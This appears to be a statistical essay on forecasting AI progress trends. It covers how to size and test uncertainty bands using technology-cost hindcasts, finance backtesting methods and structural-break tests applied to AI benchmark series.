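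Comparing widths can miss a mistake that all the forecasters shared, because the standard deviation measures only the spread around the average error. In the same data, the average forecast was too high by a little over 0.4 children after 25 years. Almost every forecast was too high, so the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction, was about the same. In the Nordic article, Keilman and Pham checked for this bias by calculating the root mean squared error, which includes it, and found that the two measures stayed fairly close. Across Europe as a whole, the shared mistake accounted for most of the error.

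Life expectancy is a closer parallel to a growing AI series, because it has risen for most of the past century. Official forecasts were too low by 1.0 to 1.3 years after one decade and by 3.2 to 3.4 years after two. Keilman and Pham suggest that forecasters missed a gradual improvement. Their own fitted models extrapolate a rise of about 0.2 years per year, in line with history. Past errors of this kind mostly reflect forecasters' reluctance to believe in the trend. An extrapolation already assumes that the trend will continue, so adding these errors to its band would allow for a mistake that doesn't apply to it.

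### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond avoid this problem because they made every forecast with the same rule. They used 66 cost records, chosen mainly because the data were available, for technologies ranging from transistors and solar modules to beer, aluminium and milk. For the 53 technologies with a statistically significant improvement, they averaged five consecutive yearly changes and extrapolated the result, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 hindcasts with horizons of up to 20 years.

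A technology with volatile costs naturally has larger errors. To pool the records, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the volatility estimated from the same five changes, and averaged the squares at each horizon. If costs follow a random walk with independent changes, the average at a horizon of h years should be

2 × (h + h²/5)

The formula gives 2.4 at one year and 60 at ten years. Its leading factor of 2 comes from estimating volatility from only five changes.

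The observed errors grew with the horizon much as this formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A band for a typical technology would therefore need to be about 40% wider on the log scale. The discrepancy was far too large to be chance, because when Farmer and Lafond simulated many copies of the data set under the model, with the same record lengths and overlapping hindcasts, the real errors lay well outside the simulated range.

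In the IMA(1,1) model, part of each year's shock carries over into the next. With a carry-over parameter of 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at almost every horizon, although the one-year errors were still at the edge of the simulated range. A parameter of 0.25, the weighted average estimated from the cost records, did worse. It was slightly too low for horizons of one to six years, and the overall distribution of errors it implied failed the simulation tests, with p-values between 0.1% and about 1%.

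### Is the explanation circular?

Because Farmer and Lafond fitted the value 0.63 to the errors, the model's match to their average size is no evidence for it. Better evidence is that this single value works for twenty forecast horizons and also gives roughly the right distribution of errors.

The model could also have failed outright. With a long record, a carry-over of θ multiplies the squared error of a distant forecast by

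(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

This comes to 1.47 for a θ of 0.25 and 1.90 for 0.63, with an upper limit of 2. Records of only five changes allow slightly more, because they understate the volatility of a correlated series. If the observed squares had been four times too large, no value of θ could have accounted for them. It therefore makes sense to check the limit before applying this method to another set of past errors.

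Something else could have doubled the squared errors. If improvement rates vary over time, for example, forecasts also miss by more than a fixed-rate model implies. The correlation measured in the cost records explains only about half of the excess. The rest may come from correlation that doesn't show up in short records, or from a different flaw in the model that the parameter happens to compensate for.

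One of Farmer and Lafond's results counts against frequent changes of trend. More history should improve forecasts if a series has a stable growth rate, but if the rate keeps shifting, a forecaster does better to ignore old data. If yearly changes are independent, using 16 past changes instead of 4 should cut the squared error of a ten-year forecast from 35 times the yearly variance to about 16 times. The actual errors shrank roughly as a model with stable parameters predicts, and forecasts using 16 changes, the longest history in the main comparison, were the most accurate. The comparison is imperfect because fewer technologies have records long enough for the larger samples, and those may be the steadier ones.

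The carry-over also matters much more for the band than for the central forecast. When Farmer and Lafond used it to adjust the central forecasts, the squared errors fell by only a few percent.

### A fifth of the hindcasts are about milk

The number of possible hindcasts rises steeply with the length of a record, so technologies with long records make up more of the sample. The US milk price fell by about 2% a year, and its 79 years of data account for 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the set, accounts for 28. Only five technologies improved by more than 0.3 a year on the natural-log scale (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing), and together they account for about 16% of the total.

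Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight doesn't change the results qualitatively. But most AI trends are faster than anything in the data, and changing the weights can't correct for the lack of faster technologies.

Up to 11 years ahead, the errors showed no significant bias, but further out, costs tended to fall more slowly than the forecasts implied. This result is hard to interpret because long horizons have the least variety. At 20 years, there are 121 hindcasts from nine technologies, and 54 of the hindcasts are about milk. Technological progress may generally slow after a decade or so, which would be important for any long extrapolation, or it may have slowed only in a handful of old industries.

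Excluding the 13 technologies probably also makes the errors look smaller, and the long-horizon bias weaker, than a forecaster at the time would have experienced, though the size of the effect is unknown. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled is more likely to fail a significance test on its full record, and hindcasts from its good years would have been badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond tested their selection by repeatedly removing a random half of the 53 remaining technologies and found a similar pattern each time, but none of those samples included the excluded 13.

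### Faster progress, larger fluctuations

Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit between volatility and the rate of improvement is

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

and it accounts for 87% of the variance. A technology that improves by 0.1 a year would have a volatility of about 0.1, and one that improves by 0.5 a year, about 0.4. They had no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

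The relationship looks less alarming when shocks are measured in months of progress. A typical yearly shock of 0.4 is large for a technology's cost, but at a rate of 0.5 a year it equals about ten months of progress. For the slower technology, a typical shock equals nearly a year. The date when a fast trend will reach a given level is therefore not necessarily harder to predict than the date for a slow trend, even though the band around the fast trend's level is much wider.

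Some of the pattern may come from how the technologies were selected. The significance test removes technologies whose improvement is small compared with their volatility, and including them would have weakened the link. The 13 it removed include American corn, which improved by 0.02 a year with a volatility of 0.17, and Brazilian ethanol, which improved by 0.05 with a volatility of 0.22. But the test can't explain the lack of fast, steady technologies, because it would have kept them. The five fastest all had a volatility of at least 0.24.

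So a forecaster who estimates very low volatility from a short, fast-growing series has some reason to distrust the estimate, because a few calm years could easily produce it.

### What the extra width did to a solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond used their results to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the 33 yearly changes in their data, the price had fallen by about 10% a year with a volatility of 0.15. Their figures imply a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% band from about $0.02 to just over $1.

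The forecast gave about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. That figure depends heavily on the carry-over parameter. The chance falls to about 3% with a carry-over of 0.25, and to about 1% if yearly changes are independent, though the central forecast stays the same. Using the past errors of other technologies, most of them unrelated to solar power, made a failure of the trend about four times as likely as the simplest model implied.

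This forecast uses only time, whereas experience curves use cumulative production. Farmer and Lafond cite a 2013 comparison by Nagy and colleagues in which the two methods forecast costs about equally well on a very similar data set. But the production figures that an experience curve needs may be harder to forecast than the cost. Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Wind power's growth rate changed sharply around 1988, and a forecast of nuclear power made in 1980 from production alone would have been far too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar production to 20% of the world's energy use by 2027, but without an error band. Developers have to pay for and build training compute, so in this respect it resembles production more than unit cost, and the 6,391 hindcasts provide little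 evidence about how such a series behaves.

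## How can one test whether past errors fit the band when there are few of them?

Farmer and Lafond could reject the simplest model of technology costs because they had thousands of hindcasts, but someone with a single AI series may have only ten errors. Most standard tests come from banking, where a risk model gets a new result every trading day. With only ten errors, a band that is much too narrow can easily pass these tests.

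Ten invented errors will show how the tests work. They come from one-year forecasts that don't overlap, and each number is an error divided by the standard deviation that the band's model predicted for it:

−0.4, +1.6, +0.3, +1.1, −0.9, +2.1, +1.5, −1.4, +0.6, +1.8

For now, we assume that the model predicts normally distributed errors and that its standard deviation was not estimated from only a few data points. An 80% band then extends 1.28 standard deviations either way, so five of the errors fall inside it and five outside.

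### Counting the misses

If the band is right and the errors are independent, the chance of exactly x misses among n errors is

(n choose x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

where p is the intended miss rate, here 0.2. The chance of five or more misses out of ten is 3.3%, so the band fails by the usual 5% standard.

However, the count has little power, meaning that it is unlikely to reject a band that is wrong. Suppose the 80% band's true coverage is only 60%. If the errors are normally distributed, they are then about 1.5 times as large as the model predicts. The test would reject the band, with five or fewer hits, only 37% of the time. Checking a 95% band instead would not help, because rejecting it takes at least three misses, and errors of the same size would produce that many only 32% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the flaw with the 80% band, a forecaster would need about 35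 independent errors.

The best-known version of this test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. As Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, explains, it compares the observed miss rate with the intended one:

2 × [(n − x) × ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − p)) + x × ln((x/n)/p)]

The statistic is zero if the two rates match. With many errors, a correct band gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. With only ten errors, the statistic for an 80% band is 4.46 if five are misses, and also 4.46 if all ten are hits (counting the second term as zero). A correct 80% band has an 11% chance of ten hits, and the 3.84 threshold would reject it 14% of the time in total, so the exact binomial calculation is safer.

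Low power is a problem even with much more data. Banks report a daily loss they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. Campbell cites Kupiec's finding that if a bank actually exceeds that loss on 3% of days, a test using a year of daily results has only a 65% chance of detecting the discrepancy. Two years of results raise the chance to about 90%. *Testing the test* (2016), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, finds that a bad model is less likely to pass if the sample is larger or the stated probability is less extreme.

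### Checking whether misses cluster

A band can have the right coverage on average and still be too narrow in turbulent periods and too wide in calm ones. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticized earlier work for checking only the average. His test asks whether a miss is more likely after another miss than after a hit:

(misses that follow a miss) / (all forecasts that follow a miss), compared with (misses that follow a hit) / (all forecasts that follow a hit)

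The misses in the invented errors show no sign of clustering. A miss follows another miss in two of four cases and follows a hit in three of five.

Ten errors can hardly show whether misses cluster. If a band misses three times out of ten, the chance that all three misses come in a row by luck is 8 in 120, or 6.7%, so three misses can never be significant evidence of clustering at the 5% level. Malecka (2021), in *Testing for a serial correlation*, cites several studies that found the power of Christoffersen's test unsatisfactory even in banking. In one comparison that Campbell describes, a test that uses the time between misses detected a faulty model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for Christoffersen's test.

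Christoffersen's test also compares only consecutive forecasts, so it can fail to detect a pattern among misses that are further apart. If misses do cluster, the cause may be a change in trend rather than in volatility.

### Comparing the size of the errors

A count ignores how far each value lies from the forecast. The error-size ratio uses that information:

R = average of (error / predicted standard deviation)²

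R should be close to 1, but it is 1.7 for the invented errors. If the errors are independent and normal, n × R follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, and a correct band would give a ratio of at least 1.7 about 7% of the time. The ratio is also a more powerful test than the count. If ten errors are 1.5 times too large, the ratio detects this 58% of the time and the count 37% of the time, with both tests set to a false-alarm rate of 3.3%.

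The expected value is only 1 if the forecaster knows the volatility. In hindcasts, the volatility comes from the last m changes before each origin, and Farmer and Lafond show that the expected ratio for a random walk is then

(m − 1) / (m − 3)

The expected ratio is 1.5 for seven past changes, 2 for five, 3 for four and infinite for three. Someone who expected a ratio of 1 from five-change hindcasts would wrongly conclude that a correct band needed to be about 40% wider. Small windows also make the ratio erratic, because an unusually low volatility estimate can produce a huge ratio from an ordinary error.

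R cannot distinguish wide scatter from a consistent bias. Seven of the ten invented errors are positive, and the average of all ten is +0.63, slightly outside the range of ±0.62 that would contain 95% of such averages if the forecasts were unbiased. The series may have been growing faster than forecast, in which case the forecaster should check the growth rate before widening the band.

### Using the whole forecast distribution

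The probability integral transform replaces each observed value with the share of the forecast distribution that lies below it. A value at the forecast median becomes 0.5, and one at the upper edge of an 80% band becomes 0.9. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, show that for correct one-step forecasts these shares are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

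A histogram of the shares can show what is wrong with the band. If too many values fall near 0 and 1, the band is too narrow, and if too many fall in the middle, it is too wide. A pile at one end suggests bias. Diebold and his coauthors prefer such charts to formal tests of evenness, because a rejection alone doesn't show what is wrong. But they had about 4,000 observations for each chart. When the shares for the ten invented errors are grouped into five equal bins from 0 to 1, the counts are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 5, instead of two in each. The five in the top bin suggest bias again, but the rest of the pattern could easily be chance.

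For smaller samples, Berkowitz (1998), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, converts each share into the matching value z of a standard normal distribution. If the forecasts are right, the z values have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation from one to the next. His test checks all three at once. A version for the mean and variance alone is

sum of z² − n − n × ln(variance of z)

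and it follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom in large samples (the variance here divides by n, not n − 1). The invented errors give 4.4. A value that high has a probability of about 11%.

In Berkowitz's simulations of an options portfolio, his full test rejected a crude risk model 88% of the time with 100 observations, while tests that only counted misses almost never did. But the test's power depends heavily on the model's flaw. When the model ignored changes in volatility, the test rejected it only about 46% of the time, even with 250 observations. The test also rejected correct models between 7% and 11% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

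The tests disagree about the same ten errors:

| Test | Result | Chance of a result at least this extreme if the band is right |
|---|---|---|
| Count of misses | 5 out of 10 | 3% |
| Clustering of misses | 2 misses directly after a miss | 74% |
| Error-size ratio | 1.7 | 7% |
| Average error | +0.63 | 5% |
| Mean and variance together | 4.4 | 11% |

An analyst who ran all five tests and reported only one could choose the result, so the analyst has to choose the test before doing the calculation.

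### Scoring rival bands

A test asks whether one band is acceptable, whereas a score compares several bands on the same errors. The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width of the band:

width + (2/p) × distance by which the value falls outside

For an 80% band, p is 0.2, so each unit of distance between the band and an outcome outside it adds 10 to the score. Lower scores are better. With a penalty of this size, a forecaster minimizes the expected score by giving an honest band, with equal chances of the outcome falling above and below it.

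The density score, or log score, uses the whole forecast distribution. It is the negative natural logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the observed value. The next table compares the original band with two wider versions.

| Band | Average interval score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 1.77 |
| 1.5 times as wide | 4.02 | 1.70 |
| Twice as wide | 5.13 | 1.83 |

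Both scores are best for the band that is 1.5 times as wide. Doubling the width catches every error, but the penalty for the extra width outweighs the gain from having no misses. However, the evidence for any widening is weak. Over ten errors, the log-score difference between the first two rows totals 0.68, so the errors are only about twice as probable under the wider band.

Different scores can also rank the same bands differently. Diebold and colleagues prove that every user should prefer the correct distribution, but that no ranking of two incorrect ones suits every user. Someone planning for unexpectedly fast AI progress might reasonably choose a band with a good upper end even if its lower end is poor.

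### Overlapping errors

All these calculations assumed ten independent errors, but real errors are rarely independent. Sixteen yearly changes contain 14 three-year spans, of which only five don't overlap. The errors of three-year forecasts made one year apart share two of their three yearly shocks, so their correlation is about 2/3. It falls to about 1/3 when the forecasts are made two years apart.

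The 14 spans therefore give about as much information about the average error as five independent spans would. They give about as much information about the size of the errors as seven would, because squared errors are less strongly correlated. An error-size test that treated them as 14 independent errors would reject a correct band roughly 10% of the time instead of 5%.

These figures assume that the growth rate is known. Hindcasts have to estimate it, and the periods used for fitting overlap too. With a five-change window, one unusually good year raises the estimated growth rate for five origins in a row. The window also uses up data, so sixteen changes leave only nine three-year hindcasts, and at most three of those have forecast periods that don't overlap.

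AI models released at about the same time have a similar problem, because they often rely on the same generation of chips and the same recent methods. If n errors have an average correlation of r with each other, then for estimating their average they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent errors. Ten models released in the same quarter with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. For estimating the size of the errors, r² replaces r, and they are worth about three.

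One way to avoid overlap is to split the forecasts into groups. For three-year forecasts, Diebold and colleagues would put origins 1, 4, 7 and so on in one group, origins 2, 5, 8 in a second, and origins 3, 6, 9 in a third. They would test each group at a third of the intended significance level and reject the forecasts if any group fails. This works with thousands of daily returns. But 14 three-year forecasts give groups of five, five and four, and the test would reject an 80% band only if it missed at least four times in one group. If the band's true coverage were 60%, the test would have at most a 20% chance of rejecting it.

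### Simulating the whole procedure

A better remedy is to keep the overlaps and measure their effect. Farmer and Lafond do this with surrogate data, which are artificial series generated by the model under test. For a single series, the steps are:

1. Fit the model to the real series.
2. Generate an artificial series of the same length from the fitted model, using random shocks.
3. Make hindcasts from the artificial series exactly as for the real one. Use the same origins, horizons and windows, and re-estimate the growth rate and volatility at every origin.
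4. Calculate the same statistic, such as the error-size ratio.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times and find the share of artificial series whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

If the share is 2%, the real errors are unusual under the model. The artificial errors overlap in the same way as the real ones, so the test needs no correction for dependence. The simulation also accounts for the small window.

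For a random walk with drift, the fitted growth rate and volatility in step 1 don't affect the result, so they can be set to 0 and 1. The true growth rate cancels out of the forecast error, and dividing by the estimated volatility removes the scale. A model with a carry-over parameter still requires a value for that parameter, because it changes the standardized errors.

The same simulation can measure the test's power if the forecaster generates series from a different model, runs the test as before, and records how often it rejects the original band. Raising the volatility alone would have no effect, since it cancels out. The model in which part of a shock carries over into the following year is more useful. With five past changes and a carry-over of 0.63, Farmer and Lafond's formula implies squared errors about 50% larger at three years but slightly smaller at one year. Testing only one-year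 errors would almost certainly miss this flaw.

A simulation cannot remove hindsight from the choice of series, and a result that fits the model doesn't prove the model right. For published forecasts, a simulation can reproduce the dates and horizons but not the forecasters' judgement.

### Pooling several series

The other way to increase power is to combine errors from several series. The forecaster first divides each error by its predicted size, which for a random walk is the scale of the band, K × √(h + h²/m). If the windows are the same length, the scaled errors from different series and horizons follow the same t distribution.

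If the windows differ in length, the forecaster should also convert each result into its probability integral transform, which puts them all on the same scale. A standardized error beyond ±3 has a chance of about 6% if the volatility is estimated from four changes, but only 1% if it is estimated from fifteen.

Pooling four independent series with ten errors each would provide 40 errors, enough for even the simple count to detect a band with 60% coverage more than 80% of the time. But pooling assumes that all the series follow the same kind of model and differ only in growth rate and volatility, which Farmer and Lafond call a bold assumption. If it is false, a band that is too wide for one series can mask one that is too narrow for another.

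The gain in power also requires shocks to be independent between series, which is doubtful even for technology costs. Farmer and Lafond appear to simulate each technology's shocks separately, but about three-quarters of their 53 technologies come from the chemical sector, where many costs probably respond to the same energy prices.

AI series are likely to be more closely linked. A larger training run can raise both a model's benchmark scores and its task time horizon, and the same few models often set the records in several series. If the errors in four series have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, ten errors from each are worth about 13 independent errors for judging bias and 16 for judging their typical size, instead of 40. There seems to be no published estimate of this correlation.

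A simulation can at least show how much the correlation matters. In each period, every artificial series receives the shock

√r × common shock + √(1 − r) × own shock

and the forecaster repeats the test with r at 0, 0.5 and 0.9. If the band fails only when r is 0, the case against it depends on an independence that AI series probably don't have.

### A procedure for 10 to 20 data points

With yearly values and a five-change window, 10 data points allow only two three-year hindcasts. Fifteen points allow seven, including up to three that don't overlap, and 20 points allow 12, including up to four. The procedure below gets as much information as possible from these few hindcasts.

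1. Before calculating any errors, write down the series, the window, the horizons and the statistic. The error-size ratio is a good main choice. The average error and the number of hits are useful as description.
2. Include the horizon that matters for the decision, even if few hindcasts reach it.
3. Make a hindcast from every possible origin with at least five changes before it. Divide each error by its predicted size and calculate the chosen statistic.
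4. Generate 10,000 artificial series under the band's model and repeat step 3 on each. If releases are irregular, use the real release dates. For a frontier series, simulate individual models and keep only the records.
5. Find the share of artificial series whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.
6. Simulate a plausible alternative, such as a carry-over of 0.63, and record how often the test would have rejected the band.
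7. Report both figures. If the test would usually miss a serious flaw, call a pass inconclusive.

The 5% threshold is only a convention. If trusting a band that is too narrow is worse than widening a good one, a looser threshold makes sense. With ten independent errors and an 80% band, rejecting the band when six or fewer errors fall inside it, instead of five or fewer, raises the false-alarm rate from 3% to 12%, but it also raises the chance of catching a band with 60% coverage from 37% to 62%. Berkowitz found a similar trade-off with 100 observations: accepting false alarms 20% of the time instead of 5% nearly doubled the power of his tests.

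## What happens to the band when the trend changes pace?

A volatility band allows for shocks around the growth rate and for error in measuring that rate, but it assumes the rate itself stays the same. Statisticians call a lasting change in a series' growth rate or volatility a regime shift, or structural break. If one happens after the forecast origin, the band can fail even if the volatility estimate is exactly right.

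### An error that grows with the horizon

If the growth rate changes by δ just after the origin and stays there, Farmer and Lafond's formula for the error of a random-walk forecast gains a third part:

error = h × δ + h × (old growth rate − estimated growth rate) + sum of the h future shocks

The new part is proportional to the horizon, and nothing in the band allows for it. The band extends c × K × √(h + h²/m) either way, where c is the multiplier from the t distribution. Setting h × δ equal to that distance gives the time at which the expected path leaves the band:

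h = (cK)² / (δ² − (cK)²/m)

The illustrative series has log growth of 1.5 a year, a volatility of 0.6 and seven past changes, and c is 1.44 for an 80% band. If growth doubles from 4.5-fold to 9-fold a year, yearly log growth rises by 0.69 and the expected path leaves the band after about two years. The table gives the times for other changes in growth.

| New growth per year | Leaves the 80% band after | Leaves the 95% band after |
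|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | never | never |
| 7-fold | 8 years | never |
| 9-fold | 2 years | 12 years |
| 12-fold | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| 20-fold (doubling time halved) | 4 months | 1.1 years |

The expected path never leaves the band if δ is smaller than cK/√m, which is 0.33 here and corresponds to 6.2-fold growth. With only seven past changes, the 80% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 3.2-fold to 6.2-fold, and the band widens fast enough to contain any rate in that range indefinitely. Growth could therefore speed up by a third and a forecaster could see only a run of errors on the same side of the forecast.

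When the expected path reaches the edge of the band, about half of the possible outcomes already lie beyond it. With 9-fold growth, the chance of a value above the 80% band is about 40% after one year and 70% after five, instead of the intended 10%. If the change comes a year after the origin, the expected path doesn't leave the band until 4.3 years after the origin, because the band has widened in the meantime.

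### Looking for a break

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares one trend line with two. The analyst fits a single line to all n points on the log scale and adds up the squared residuals to get S1. Separate lines for the points before and after the suspected date give a smaller total, S2. The test statistic measures whether the improvement is more than two extra parameters would usually bring:

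F = [(S1 − S2) / 2] / [S2 / (n − 4)]

With 17 points and independent noise, F exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time if there is no break. But this threshold is valid only if the break date is chosen without using the data. Someone who notices a bend in a chart and then tests the release date of a famous model near it has used the data to choose the date.

If the date of the break is unknown, analysts usually calculate F at every possible date and take the largest value. This maximum needs its own critical values because testing more dates makes a high F more likely by chance. If there were no break and the results at 12 possible dates were independent, at least one F would pass the 5% threshold 46% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%. Analysts can find the right threshold by simulating many series without a break and calculating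 the largest F in each.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used such a scan on a measure of how well AI systems design machine-learning experiments. In each of eight tasks, the system proposes experiments and a second AI agent, the same one for every system, carries them out. Each run is limited to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The measure, called the compute multiplier, is the processor time the best human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the system needs to reach it. A system that needs 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result has a multiplier of 2.

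They evaluated 20 models and fitted trends to the 17 that were at the frontier when they came out. A single line accounted for 82% of the variance in the log of the compute multiplier, and two lines accounted for 96%. The largest F statistic for a break was 26.5, at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Fewer than one in a thousand simulated series without a break had a maximum that high. The doubling time was 14.0 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0). The earlier doubling time is especially uncertain because only six of the 17 models came out before GPT-5.2.

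The date of the change is also uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs and repeated the scan 1,000 times, it placed the change at 11 December in 48% of cases and at the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. Their interval for the later doubling time accounts for this uncertainty. Holding the date fixed would have narrowed the interval to between 2.3 and 4.8 months and overstated its precision.

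The same runs also gave a performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of how quickly the system reached them. Its largest F was 7.2, again at GPT-5.2. For a date fixed in advance, an F of 7.2 from 17 points would have a probability of about 0.8%, low enough for most analysts to accept a break. In the scan's simulations, the probability was 12%, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. Growth in research ability therefore sped up when they measured it by computing time saved, but not when they measured it by the quality of the result.

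### False breaks

Jaffe and Sherburn's simulated series resample the residuals around a single line, so their noise is independent. If shocks accumulate, the residuals wander away from a line and back in long arcs, and two lines fit much better than one even though the growth rate never changed. For a random walk with n evenly spaced points, the expected sum of squared residuals around a fitted line is

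K² × (n² − 4) / 15

Halving n cuts this sum of squared residuals to about a quarter, so two lines, each fitted to half the points, together leave about half the original sum. With 17 points, a split in the middle typically gives an F of about 7, far above the 3.8 threshold, and the typical F rises with more points. If the analyst has assumed the wrong kind of noise, a longer record therefore makes a false break more likely.

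The F of 26.5 in *TasteVal* is much larger than 7, but it is the maximum over a dozen dates. Only a simulation with accumulating shocks and the real release dates could show how unusual it is. A rough check is to measure growth between endpoints, as in the random-walk model. The multiplier rose about tenfold in the two and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and about eightfold in the roughly nine months from GPT-5.2 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the natural-log scale, growth rose from 0.9 a year to 2.7, a difference of 1.8.

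With a volatility of 0.6, growth rates measured over two such periods would differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.78, so the observed difference is 2.3 standard deviations. That would be significant if the break date had been fixed in advance, but it is weak evidence when a scan picked the date. Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit would imply a volatility of about 1.05 for a series with this average growth rate, which would make the difference only 1.3 standard deviations. The break in *TasteVal* is convincing if the noise is mostly measurement error, but unproven if real shocks accumulate.

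Jaffe and Sherburn's robustness checks don't settle this, because they all compare F with a threshold for independent noise. The checks varied the tasks, the reference points and the set of models, and at least 82% of the draws in every variation still showed a break.

Selection also produces false breaks. If analysts scan ten independent AI series that have no break, using a test with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. The series that appears to have a break is also the most likely to get attention. Jaffe and Sherburn reported both the scan that found a break and the one that didn't, so readers can make some allowance for selection, but nobody keeps a similar count for AI trends as a whole.

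### A detector that raises many false alarms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. The research organization Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The paper then tests a break detector on artificial data before using it on real models. The detector fits a line with one bend to the frontier models' scores, estimates the date of the bend, and reports an acceleration if the slope has increased by more than a chosen ratio.

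In the artificial data, capability rose in a straight line and then sped up, and each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. If the acceleration applied to every model and the noise was moderate, the detector found a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which grew about fourfold on average when noise rose from half to four times the baseline level. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

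The detector also flagged accelerations in data that had none. Its false positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. If someone thought there was a 20% chance of a real acceleration in a given period, an alarm would raise that estimate only to about 40%, even if the detector never missed one.

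Detection within three months probably also depends on the artificial noise, which was independent from one model to the next. In the illustrative random walk, if the log growth rate doubles from 1.5 to 3.0, the expected difference between the old and new rates takes more than eight months to reach two standard deviations, even if the forecaster knows when the change happened. For the smaller change from 4.5-fold to 9-fold growth, the difference takes about five years to reach that threshold, three years longer than the expected path takes to leave the 80% band.

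On the real data, the detector put the bend in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a ratio of 1.95, which fell just short of the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for a detection. But the detector produced so many false positives that a ratio of 2.05 wouldn't have proved an acceleration either.

A more serious weakness is that the main data start in 2023, so the earlier slope is estimated from at most 16 months of data. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the bend moved to mid-2024. Both analyses show a speedup at roughly the same time, which is some evidence of a real change. Growth in task time horizons also seems to have sped up in 2024, but those data come from many of the same models and so provide little independent support. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length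 before they answer, are the obvious explanation. The first of them came out several months after the April date, so either that estimate is a few months off or something else contributed.

### Are breaks common enough to defeat forecasting?

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data on technology costs contain several clear breaks, but argue that breaks are too small and too rare to prevent useful forecasts. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry, who studied macroeconomic forecasts, are much more pessimistic. They argue that forecasts fail mainly because a series' average level or growth rate shifts unexpectedly, and that poorly estimated parameters matter much less.

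The two views differ partly because Farmer and Lafond measure the average size of thousands of errors, whereas Clements and Hendry try to explain why forecasts sometimes go badly wrong. Rare breaks in a trend could have little effect on the average and still cause most of the worst misses.

Allowing for breaks in the trend widens the band more at longer horizons. Suppose the illustrative series has a 10% chance each year of a break that doubles or halves its annual growth factor. The band would then need to be about 20% wider at three years and more than 75% wider at ten. The squared error from breaks grows roughly with the cube of the horizon, because a longer forecast is more likely to include a break and leaves more time for the error to grow afterward.

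This lets us test the pessimistic view on technology costs. If breaks were frequent, the squared errors of the hindcasts should have diverged increasingly from the simple random-walk prediction as the horizon grew. Farmer and Lafond had thought this quite likely, since technological change often alters how a series behaves. Instead, the squared errors stayed at roughly twice the prediction, so frequent breaks probably don't explain the excess. This evidence is weakest at the longest horizons, where few technologies remain.

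This result probably does not carry over to AI, because reasoning models may have changed the pace of AI progress more abruptly than a new method is likely to have changed that of a slowly improving industrial product. However, both AI breaks described here are uncertain, and neither series is long enough to show how often such changes occur.

### How much of the past to use

A forecaster who suspects a break has to decide whether to keep the older data. Suppose that growth in the illustrative series rose from 4.5-fold to 9-fold three years ago. The seven-year record mixes both rates, so it gives a growth estimate of about 6-fold on average. The break also raises the estimated volatility from 0.6 to about 0.7. Using only the last three years gives the right growth rate on average, but the estimate is noisier. The typical error in the log growth rate, including both bias and noise, is 0.46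 with seven years of data and 0.35 with three.

The short window gives the better estimate here because the break is large. If growth had risen to less than about 7-fold, the long window would have been more accurate despite its four outdated years. The short window also produces a wider band. With three past changes instead of seven and the same volatility, the 80% band for a three-year forecast extends by a factor of 16 in either direction instead of 6.

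Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows of past data gave better forecasts. This held when they extended the comparison from 16 past changes to 35, though only five technologies had enough data at 35. But the finding is an average, so it can't help much with a particular series that seems to have just changed pace.

Swedish mortality shows how hard the choice can be even with a century of data. Lundström and Qvist, writing in Lutz and Goldstein, found shifts in its trend around 1950 and 1980. Their life expectancy figures allow a simple hindcast from 1980, which extrapolates the average yearly gain since either 1950 or 1900:

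| | Observed in 1980 | Forecast for 2001, using 1950–1980 | Forecast for 2001, using 1900–1980 | Observed in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 72.8 | 74.9 | 78.6 | 77.6 |
| Women | 78.9 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 82.1 |

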